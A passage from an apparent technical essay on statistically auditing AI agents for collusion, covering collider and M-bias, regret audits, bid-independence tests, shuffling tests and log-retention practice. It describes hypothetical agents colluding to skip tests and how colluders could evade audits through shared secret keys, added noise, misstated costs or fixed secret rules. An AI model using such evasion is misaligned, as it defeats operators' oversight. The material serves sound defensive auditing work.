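For example, suppose A's decision is random and influences B's. On easy tasks, B skips the tests 50% of the time if A does and 10% if A does not. On hard tasks, the figures are 90% and 50%. The odds ratio is 9 for each kind of task, but 5.4 over all episodes if both kinds are equally common. Neither odds ratio is biased, as they describe different comparisons.

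This also makes it risky to keep a variable merely because adjusting for it changes the estimate by more than 10%, as some epidemiologists do. VanderWeele warns that this practice can select a collider. Agreement between the two results doesn't prove that either is right, since both would be wrong if the log omitted an important shared cause.

### The dispute over variables fixed in advance

A variable can be a collider even if it is fixed before the agents start, and the risk label in the table may be one. Suppose a different team sets up each agent, and each team is careless in a random half of episodes. An agent skips the tests 80% of the time after a careless setup and 20% after a careful one. A scheduler labels the episode "high risk" if at least one team was careless, and neither agent sees the label.

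Over all episodes, the agents' decisions are independent. Among high-risk episodes, the odds ratio is 0.49, because if A's team was careful, B's must have been careless. Statisticians call this *M-bias*, after the shape of the graph when the two hidden causes are at the top:

A's decision ← A's team → label ← B's team → B's decision

Pearl and Rubin argued heatedly about M-bias. Ian Shrier had asked Rubin whether adjusting for background variables could increase bias. In *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score*, Pearl (2008) answered that it could, because an unadjusted comparison can be free of bias until the analyst conditions on a collider.

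Pearl (2009), in *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, discusses an example from Rubin's work on litigation against American tobacco companies, which listed seat-belt use among the variables to adjust for. Seat-belt use reflects people's attitudes to social norms, which may affect whether they smoke, and their attitudes to health, which may affect their risk of lung disease. It does not itself affect smoking or lung disease. If the two attitudes are unrelated in the population, adjusting for seat-belt use links them and so creates a false association between smoking and lung disease.

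Pearl quotes Rubin as replying that declining to condition on some observed variables is "nonscientific ad hockery". Rubin held that Bayesian reasoning requires analysts to condition on everything they observe. Rubin also thought M-bias was very rare and compared it to balancing a cone on its tip. Zhao quotes another remark, in which Rubin could not think of a credible real case for deliberately leaving treated and untreated groups different on a true background variable.

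Pearl objected that M-bias does not require a delicate balance of numbers. If two people toss coins and a bell tends to ring when the coins match, the tosses are independent because of how coins work. Nobody who knew this would analyze the tosses separately according to whether the bell rang. Pearl also argued that Bayesians should use their causal knowledge when deciding what to condition on.

Pearl is right that the bias exists, but that doesn't settle how much it matters. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculated its size in a linear model where the treatment has no effect and the hidden causes are independent:

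**False effect after adjustment = −abcd / (1 − (ab)²)**

Here a and b are the strengths of the links from one hidden cause to the treatment and to the collider, and c and d are the strengths of the links from the other hidden cause to the collider and to the outcome. All variables have a standard deviation of 1. If each link is 0.2, the false effect is −0.0016, and if each is 0.3, it is −0.0082. The effect is small because its size is roughly the product of the four link strengths, which are all below 1.

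Ordinary confounding can pass through only two links, so it tends to be larger. Ding and Miratrix also considered a variable that is both a collider and a confounder. When every link is 0.2, adjusting for this variable changes the bias from 0.056 to −0.0017. If the variable is not a confounder but its two hidden causes are correlated at 0.2, adjusting for it reduces the bias by about 29%. They think seat-belt use probably resembles these mixed cases, since income and family background are likely to affect both kinds of attitude.

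Ding and Miratrix's advice to adjust in most cases seems sound for studies of people, but less so for agents. In *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment*, they agree that M-bias is likely to be large when a system is close to deterministic. They consider such systems fairly rare in the social sciences, but software is often nearly deterministic, and an agent may follow a clear instruction almost every time. With every link at 0.7, the formula for M-bias gives −0.32.

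The risk label shows the same pattern. If agents skip the tests 60% of the time after a careless setup and 40% after a careful one, the odds ratio among high-risk episodes is 0.93, which few auditors would notice. If those rates are 95% and 5%, the odds ratio is 0.11.

The auditor should find out whether the label could have influenced either agent, perhaps by changing the label and rerunning the agents. If it could not have, the auditor should not adjust for it. If it could have, the auditor should adjust for both the label and which teams were careless, if the log contains that information. If the label's role remains unclear, the auditor should report the results with and without adjustment. When all the links are weak, adjusting is usually less risky than not adjusting, but neither choice is a safe default for agents that almost always follow instructions.

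### Auditing each agent for regret

Some tests avoid sorting by joint outcomes. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose examining each seller's pricing algorithm separately. They count a seller as non-collusive if its prices are close to the most profitable response to what its rivals and customers are doing.

They measure this by *calibrated regret*. The auditor groups the rounds by the price the seller charged, finds the replacement for each price that would have earned the most, and averages the gain over all rounds:

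**Calibrated regret = the largest average of (profit at the replacement price − profit at the actual price)**

Suppose a seller with no costs charges 2 in half its rounds and sells in 30% of those rounds, earning an average of 0.6 in each. At a price of 1, it would have sold in 80% of them and earned an average of 0.8. If its prices in the other rounds were already the best available, its average regret across all rounds is half of 0.2, or 0.1.

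Correlated prices are not suspicious under this definition if each seller is responding sensibly to the market. Hotels in a business district, for example, may all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher. The auditor therefore doesn't need to identify every shared cause. The audit should also avoid collider bias if it includes every round. Keeping only rounds with a sale would make every high price look like a good decision.

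Grouping by price matters because comparing a seller's profit with what one fixed price would have earned can miss collusion. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, one of two sellers can tell which customers value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so the simpler measure shows no regret. Calibrated regret detects the problem because the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

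The original audit requires the algorithm to give every price some chance of being chosen in every round, so that the auditor can use inverse probability weighting to estimate what other prices would have earned. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. For prices the seller never tries, it assumes the highest regret compatible with the data.

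Regret audits can catch some behaviour that conditioning on the full history misses, such as when the two sellers in the earlier example copy each other's last price. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that a regret audit can identify algorithms that have learned tit-for-tat, which rewards and punishes rivals by copying their last move.

A seller can pass an audit by acting as though its costs were higher than they are. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated learning algorithms that settled on prices above the competitive level. The algorithms failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the auditor allowed for costs far above the true ones.

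Failing the test does not prove collusion either. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, point out that a firm may make mistakes, hold wrong beliefs about its rivals, or sell below cost today because experience will lower its future production costs. They regard the definition of competitive behaviour in such markets as an open question. This seriously limits the test's use for agents, because they often change the environment they will work in later and seldom have a profit that anyone can calculate.

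Colluders can also pass without misrepresenting their costs. Xu and colleagues describe a scheme in which bidders use a shared secret key to turn public data about each auction into the same random number. They all bid a little more than usual when the number is high and a little less when it is low. Each bidder's own record looks normal because the number is new in every auction.

The scheme hurts the seller, who receives the highest bid. If two bids are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 2/3 when they are independent, 1/2 when they are identical, and 3/4 when one bidder bids high whenever the other bids low. Alternating in this way would therefore cost the colluders money.

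A regret audit doesn't help here, because honest bidders are noisy too. In one model Xu and colleagues tested, independent bidders could have gained 0.0193 on average by bidding better, compared with 0.0047 for bidders whose noise was almost identical. An audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would also pass the colluders. Xu and colleagues checked this pattern by simulation but have not proved it in general.

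### Testing whether bids are independent

A test that compares two bidders' bids can detect the scheme with the secret key. Bajari and Ye (2003) derived two conditions that competitive bids should meet. The first is *conditional independence*: once the analyst controls for all publicly observable cost information, the firms' bids should be unrelated. Cartel members may break this condition by submitting "phantom" bids, which they intend to lose, to appear competitive.

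The other condition is *exchangeability*, which means that a firm's bid should depend on its rivals' costs and not on who the rivals are. If a firm bids cautiously against one rival and aggressively against another with the same costs, it may be colluding with the first. An auditor could test agents similarly by replacing B with another agent that has the same abilities and resources, and checking whether A's behaviour changes.

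Both conditions apply to the bids, so the auditor should include losing bids as well as winning ones. The conditions also require a complete record of public information, some of which results from earlier auctions. Chassang and Ortner mention markets in which a firm's costs rise with its backlog of work. Two firms' backlogs depend on who won earlier auctions, and therefore on both firms' past bids. An auditor who adjusts for the backlogs should also include those bids, for the same reason that one who adjusts for the build state should include the agents' first decisions.

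The test can wrongly flag honest bidders who share information that the auditor lacks, such as a private forecast of steel prices. The high correlations among honest bidders on Ethereum suggest that this problem can be severe. The test can also miss a cartel whose members know about the test and add independent random amounts to their phantom bids, which leaves the bids unrelated once the auditor has adjusted for costs.

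A simpler weakness of exchangeability is that an agent may treat a familiar partner differently because it has learned that the partner is reliable, without any agreement between them.

### Comparing pairs that could not have communicated

An auditor can ask whether two agents' actions are more closely related than those of agents that had no chance to coordinate, rather than whether they are independent. The auditor can make these comparison pairs by matching agent A's action from one episode with agent B's action from another episode that had the same task, instructions and model versions.

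Suppose every agent skips the tests 80% of the time on half the tasks and 20% of the time on the other half. Two independent agents would have an odds ratio of 4.5 over all episodes. The comparison pairs would have the same odds ratio, since they share only the task. If the real pairs instead had an odds ratio of 8, and chance could not explain the gap, something within the episodes would have to account for it. The auditor could conclude this without knowing which features of a task matter, as long as both kinds of pair share them.

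The comparison pairs must also use the same base models as the real pairs. The earlier bidding experiment showed a slight similarity between copies of one model, which the auditor could otherwise mistake for coordination.

This method doesn't correct for a biased filter. In the earlier example, where the monitor mostly needs both actions to flag an episode, the two independent agents' actions had an odds ratio of 6.4 among the 608 flagged episodes. Pairing A's action from one flagged episode with B's from another would give an odds ratio of about 1. The filter alone would cause this difference, which would look like strong evidence of coordination. The auditor should draw both same-episode and cross-episode pairs from all episodes, or from a random sample of them.

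Even with complete logs, real and comparison pairs can differ without any agreement between the agents. One agent may have reacted to the other's work, or a server failure may have disrupted both. Matching episodes by time helps control for outages that last for hours, but not for a brief fault that affects a single episode.

The method can also miss a standing agreement. If every copy of A and B follows the same secret rule in every episode, such as skipping the tests on tasks with a particular word in the title, the comparison pairs will follow it too. Running each agent with partners from outside the suspected group wouldn't reveal the rule either, since each agent can follow it alone. The auditor would have to change the word in the title and see whether the agents' decisions change.

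## What can be learned when only flagged or successful runs were kept

Incidents are rare, storage costs money and people read logs slowly, so an operator may have deleted all but the flagged episodes before an audit begins. Idowu and colleagues warn that complete records of a large multi-agent system can overwhelm traditional auditing.

The dataset in *SearchAuditor* (2026) leaves out successful runs, like the failure-only datasets described earlier. But *SearchAuditor* also reports that 1,674 of 3,288 gradable runs failed, so readers at least know that the failure rate was 51%.

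### What flagged logs are good for

An auditor can reconstruct a single incident from flagged logs, as in the Hugging Face investigation, because messages in which agents agree on a plan are evidence of coordination regardless of how the logs were selected.

Flagged logs also help auditors list what can go wrong. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) describes a system that sorts through repetitive failures and keeps a varied selection. Such a selection deliberately overrepresents rare failures, so it is unsuitable for estimating how common they are.

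Flagged logs alone do not show how often agents act across all episodes. In the earlier example of 10,000 episodes, with two independent agents and a monitor much more likely to flag an episode when both act, both agents acted in 53% of flagged episodes but only 4% of all episodes. An association between agents' actions in flagged logs is not a sign of collusion either, since these independent agents had an odds ratio of 6.4 in the flagged episodes.

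Some filters make it impossible to estimate the association between the agents' actions from the kept runs. The slow-server monitor never flagged an episode in which neither agent ran a heavy job, so the auditor had 100 episodes in each of the other three groups and none in that one. The same flagged logs are consistent with an odds ratio of 1 if 100 episodes are missing, 4 if 400 are missing, and 0.25 if 25 are missing.

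### Keeping one unflagged episode in eight

The easiest fix is to keep a random sample of the unflagged episodes. The average results below assume that the operator in the 10,000-episode example keeps every flagged episode and one in eight of the others.

| | Flagged, all kept | Unflagged, one in eight kept | Kept episodes, each counted once | Kept episodes, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both act | 320 | 10 | 330 | 400 |
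| Only A acts | 80 | 190 | 270 | 1,600 |
| Only B acts | 80 | 190 | 270 | 1,600 |
| Neither acts | 128 | 784 | 912 | 6,400 |
| Total | 608 | 1,174 | 1,782 | 10,000 |
| Odds ratio | 6.4 | 0.22 | 4.1 | 1 |

Pooling the kept episodes gives an odds ratio of 4.1 because flagged episodes are still heavily overrepresented. Counting each unflagged episode eight times restores the original proportions and gives an odds ratio of 1. This is the simplest form of inverse probability weighting. The auditor needs to know only the chance that the operator kept each episode, not how the monitor works.

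Keeping fewer logs reduces precision somewhat. With all 10,000 logs, a 95% interval around an odds ratio of 1 would run from about 0.88 to 1.13. With the 1,782 kept logs, it runs from about 0.78 to 1.29. This is slightly narrower than the interval from 1,782 logs chosen at random, because the flagged logs contain most of the episodes in which both agents acted. Keeping even one unflagged episode in 80, or about 117 logs, would give an interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.1, which is too wide to detect weak coordination but narrow enough to show that the odds ratio of 6.4 was spurious.

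The same method works when an operator keeps every success and a sample of the failures. The weighting corrects only for the selection, so the auditor must still stratify the weighted runs by task and other shared causes.

### When nobody recorded the chances

Sometimes the auditor has to estimate how likely each log was to be kept. Suppose an operator kept every log for the first month and kept only the flagged ones after that. The auditor could use the first month to estimate how often the monitor flags each combination of actions, then weight the later flagged episodes accordingly. This works only if the monitor has not changed and flags each combination at least some of the time.

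In the 10,000-episode example, the commonly used logistic regression without an interaction estimates the chance of a flag as 60% when both agents act, 10% when one does and 0.8% when neither does. The true figures are 80%, 5% and 2%. Weighting the flagged episodes by these estimates makes the error worse, raising the odds ratio from 6.4 to about 13.

A log-additive model without an interaction would leave the odds ratio at 6.4, because the omitted interaction accounts for all of the bias. With an interaction, either model reproduces all four chances and the weighted odds ratio is 1. Gkatzionis and colleagues recommend including interactions in any weighting model, and prefer flexible models to the plain logistic one. The model should also include anything else that links the actions to the flag, such as the task if the monitor is stricter on some tasks.

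### Recovering the answer from a few extra fields

*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) shows how to use a causal graph to tell when selected data are enough to estimate a probability for the whole population. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often agent B acts, given what agent A did. The auditor can learn this from flagged logs alone only if B's action is unrelated to the flag among runs where A did the same thing. When both actions affect the flag, no method can recover the answer from flagged logs without further assumptions, however many logs there are.

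The odds ratio is more robust because it stays correct when only one of the two actions affects the flag. But *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) points out that it too cannot be recovered when both do.

Knowing the chances of inclusion is one way around this result. Another is having a small amount of data on every episode, including the unflagged ones. Suppose the monitor now reacts only to server load, which is high whenever at least one agent runs a heavy job. It flags half of the high-load episodes and a tenth of the low-load ones. Two independent agents, A and B, each run a heavy job half the time. Out of 400 episodes, the monitor flags 50 in which both ran one, 50 in which only A did, 50 in which only B did and 10 in which neither did. Among flagged episodes, B runs a heavy job 50% of the time when A does and 83% of the time when A does not.

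The operator has deleted the unflagged logs but kept two fields for every episode, A's action and the load. Bareinboim and colleagues show that the auditor can then take B's behaviour at each load from the flagged logs, and average it using the loads in all episodes:

- **When A ran a job**, the load was always high, and B ran its job in half of the flagged episodes. The answer is 50%.
- **When A did not**, the load was high in half of all episodes. B ran its job in every flagged high-load episode and in no flagged low-load one. The answer is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0%, which is also 50%.

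The method removes the false turn-taking because B's action affects the flag only through the load, and because the monitor flagged at least a few episodes at each load.

Bareinboim and colleagues also stress that randomised experiments do not remove selection bias. If an auditor assigned private channels to pairs of agents by coin toss but then compared only the flagged episodes, the comparison would still be biased.

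Simple totals are of limited help. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* uses facts such as response rates and population averages to narrow the range of possible answers. In the 10,000-episode example, suppose the operator kept the 608 flagged logs and three totals: the number of episodes, the number in which A acted and the number in which B acted. The true odds ratio must be at least 0.72, but it could be over 2,000. These totals rule out strong turn-taking but not collusion. Adding the number of episodes in which *both* agents acted would determine the odds ratio exactly.

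### Why shuffling gives a false alarm

A shuffling test runs thousands of rounds of the cross-episode pairing described earlier and checks whether the real pairs differ from the shuffled ones. Like a single round, it gives a false alarm when the auditor has logs only from flagged episodes.

Both agents act in 320 of the 608 flagged episodes. Shuffling produces about 263 such episodes, and rarely more than 275. The test correctly detects that the actions are dependent, but it can't distinguish coordination from the dependence that the flag created.

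The proper comparison is with independent agents who faced the same monitor:

1. Estimate how often each agent acts, using the weighted sample of all episodes.
2. Simulate agents that act independently at those rates.
3. Apply the monitor's flagging rule to the simulated episodes and discard those it does not flag.
4. Calculate the odds ratio among the rest, and repeat many times.

In this example, about 95% of the simulations would give an odds ratio between 4.4 and 9.3, so the observed 6.4 is unremarkable. A pair with a true odds ratio of 3 would have an odds ratio of about 19 among flagged episodes, well outside that range. For two yes/no actions, the earlier formula gives the expected value without simulation. Simulation is useful when the auditor measures something more complicated, such as the timing of messages among ten agents.

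Tenzer, Mandel and Zuk (2019), in *Testing Independence under Biased Sampling*, trace the problem back to a 1913 study of disabled children, which noted that a child's birth order must correlate with family size. Shuffling children between families would produce impossible pairs, such as a fifth child in a family with three children.

A corrected shuffle swaps partners between two episodes at a rate that depends on how likely the monitor was to flag the new pairs. Suppose both agents acted in one episode and neither acted in the other. Swapping partners would produce one episode in which only A acted and one in which only B did. The monitor would flag both original episodes with probability 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, and both new ones with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The program therefore accepts this swap 16% of the time, but it always accepts the reverse. After many swaps, the odds ratio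 in the shuffled data settles around 6.4, which is the right benchmark.

Tenzer and colleagues compared the corrected shuffle with a simulation-based test similar to the one above. The simulation-based test was much more sensitive than the shuffle when it had good estimates of each variable's own distribution. In one case with a correlation of 0.5 and 100 observations, it detected the dependence every time, while the shuffle detected it 19% of the time. But in another case, where the variables were independent, it gave a false alarm 99.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the shuffle, probably because the estimates wrongly assumed that the two variables had the same distribution.

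Estimating each agent's separate behaviour from flagged logs alone is also risky. Tenzer and colleagues show that selection can make data from independent variables look much like data from strongly dependent ones, so a test that relies on such estimates may miss real coordination. A random sample of unflagged episodes avoids this problem because it shows how often each agent acts.

### How strong the filter would have to be

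If the unflagged logs are permanently lost, the auditor can still check whether the filter could have produced the whole association. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) derives limits on the size of such bias, using risk ratios instead of odds ratios.

Among the flagged episodes in the running example, B acts 80% of the time when A does and 38% of the time when A does not, a risk ratio of 2.08. Suppose the auditor is willing to assume that B acts more often in flagged episodes than in unflagged ones, whatever A does. Then the filter can inflate the risk ratio by at most

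**(chance that B acts when A acts, flagged episodes) / (chance that B acts when A acts, unflagged episodes)**

The top figure is 80%, so the filter can explain everything only if the bottom figure is about 38% or less. The bottom figure is 5%, which makes the limit 80/5 = 16, so the filter could easily be responsible. An auditor without unflagged logs would have to guess the bottom figure, but a few dozen unflagged episodes in which A acted would be enough to show that it is well below 38%.

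The limit is the most by which the filter could have multiplied the risk ratio. Here the limit was 16, but the filter only doubled the ratio. The calculation can rule out a filter as the explanation for an apparent sign of collusion, but it can't show that the filter caused it.

Smith and VanderWeele also cover hidden factors that affect both the outcome and selection, provided that the outcome has no other link to selection once the exposure is known. This is the formula behind the ceilings quoted earlier for the obesity paradox. Their main example is a Brazilian study that found an odds ratio of 73.1 between Zika infection in pregnancy and microcephaly, an abnormally small head. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. Suppose poor access to medical care doubled the risk of microcephaly, and was also linked to which pregnancies entered the study, by factors of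 1.7 among infected women and 1.5 among the others. The most that selection could have inflated the result is

**(2 × 1.7) / (2 + 1.7 − 1) × (2 × 1.5) / (2 + 1.5 − 1) = 1.51**

Dividing 73.1 by 1.51 leaves 48.4, which is still a very large effect. To explain the result away, each of the four factors would have to be about 16.6, and Smith and VanderWeele note that epidemiologists rarely see risk ratios that large.

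That argument is weaker for agents. Engineers design monitors to react strongly to particular actions, and the running example gave a ratio of 16 without any special effort to make it large. *SelectionBias* (2023), which describes software for these calculations, adds that the inputs are hard to specify when several variables affect selection. So in most audits, I expect these limits to show that a result is fragile more often than they show that it is safe.

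### Reviewers who check only flagged episodes

Review adds another filter. Doctors often confirm a diagnosis only in patients whose first test was positive, so they never find the cases that the test missed. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed this *verification bias* in medical tests in 1983.

Suppose agents collude in 100 of 10,000 episodes. A monitor flags 80 of these and 495 honest episodes. Reviewers who read only the 575 flagged logs can correctly report that 14% of them show collusion. But the 20 missed cases are not in those logs, so the monitor appears to catch all collusion when it catches 80%.

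If the reviewers also read a random one in 20 of the 9,425 unflagged episodes, they will find about one more case. Adding it to the 80 flagged cases without weighting suggests that the monitor catches 80 of 81, or 99%. Counting it 20 times, because only one in 20 unflagged episodes was read, gives the correct figure of 80 of 100. Begg and Greenes's correction follows the same logic, and assumes that the decision to check a case depends only on recorded information such as the test result. Because the estimate relies on a single missed case, the 95% interval for the monitor's success rate runs from roughly 40% to 99%. Operators who want to know what their monitors miss therefore need to read many more unflagged logs.

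*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) applied several checks to 107 sessions. At least one check flagged 55 of them, but the check on execution traces flagged only six, so that check alone would have missed 89% of the flagged sessions. This percentage counts every flag as a real problem and excludes any problem that all the checks missed.

Unflagged episodes are also useful for testing reviewers. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that judges based on GPT-6 answered "no mistake" for only one of 47 failed runs, but also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. Of two human annotators who reviewed the same ten successful runs, one reported no mistakes and the other reported mistakes in one run. Ten runs is a small sample, but the gap is large. Someone who read only the failed runs could not have found it, and might have thought the judges were thorough.

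Restricting an analysis to checked cases to avoid detection bias can introduce collider bias. Smith and VanderWeele describe a 1978 study by Horwitz and Feinstein, who worried that doctors were more likely to detect cancer of the womb lining in women who took oestrogen. Horwitz and Feinstein therefore compared only women who had undergone a diagnostic procedure, and the odds ratio fell from 11.98 to 2.30. But oestrogen and cancer can both cause the symptoms that lead to the procedure, so the restriction introduced collider bias.

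### What operators should log and retain

Operators should keep a random sample of unflagged episodes, chosen without regard to how the episodes went. One practical way to choose is to hash each run's ID, which turns it into a number that looks random. *PrefixGuard* (2026) used this method to select failed runs for review. It took 125 runs from each of four benchmarks and reported between 365 and 2,318 failures per benchmark. Readers can therefore weight each reviewed run by the number of failures it represents, which ranges from about 3 to 19 depending on the benchmark. An operator could add a secret key to the hash so that agents can't predict which episodes will be kept.

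The operator should record with each log the chance that it would be kept and the reason it was kept. Otherwise, if the sampling rate changes from one in eight to one in fifty, a later auditor won't know which weight to use. Employees will also save some episodes because they look interesting. Those are useful as case studies, but the auditor should leave them out of the weighted estimate unless the flag or the random draw would have kept them anyway.

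The operator should store every version of the flagging rule, with its thresholds and dates. If the monitor is a language model, this includes the model version and the prompt. The auditor doesn't need the rule to weight runs by their known chances of being kept, but does need it to simulate independent agents. If old unflagged logs were kept, the auditor can also run a new monitor on them and compare its flags with the old monitor's.

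Discarding damaged logs is also a filter, because the agents' actions may have caused the damage. Tompsett, Zylbersztejn and colleagues (2022), in *Target Trial Emulation and Bias Through Missing Eligibility Data*, simulated medical studies that dropped patients with incomplete records. In one of the harder scenarios, the estimated treatment effect was about 8% too low. The bias disappeared when they used everyone in the original population and filled in the missing values statistically, but they knew which variables to use because they had generated the data. An operator should at least keep a short entry for each damaged log so that an auditor can count them.

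An analyst can also lose records when combining files. Murtuza at first matched none of the wiki's 5,217 deletions to a page's history, because the page names differed between two files. After fixing the names, Murtuza matched 3,969. Consistent identifiers for agents, episodes and shared resources would prevent such losses.

Auditors need more than the transcript to rerun episodes. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, researchers could replay only 70 of 94 runs, because the others printed values that changed between executions. Storing random seeds and the outputs of outside tools would make more episodes repeatable.

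Before deleting any logs, the operator can also count the episodes in each of the four combinations of two agents' actions, separately for each task and model version. These counts take almost no space and give the odds ratio without weighting. They cover only the actions someone thought to count, so they can't replace a random sample of full logs, but they may be all the operator can keep if privacy rules require it to delete the logs.
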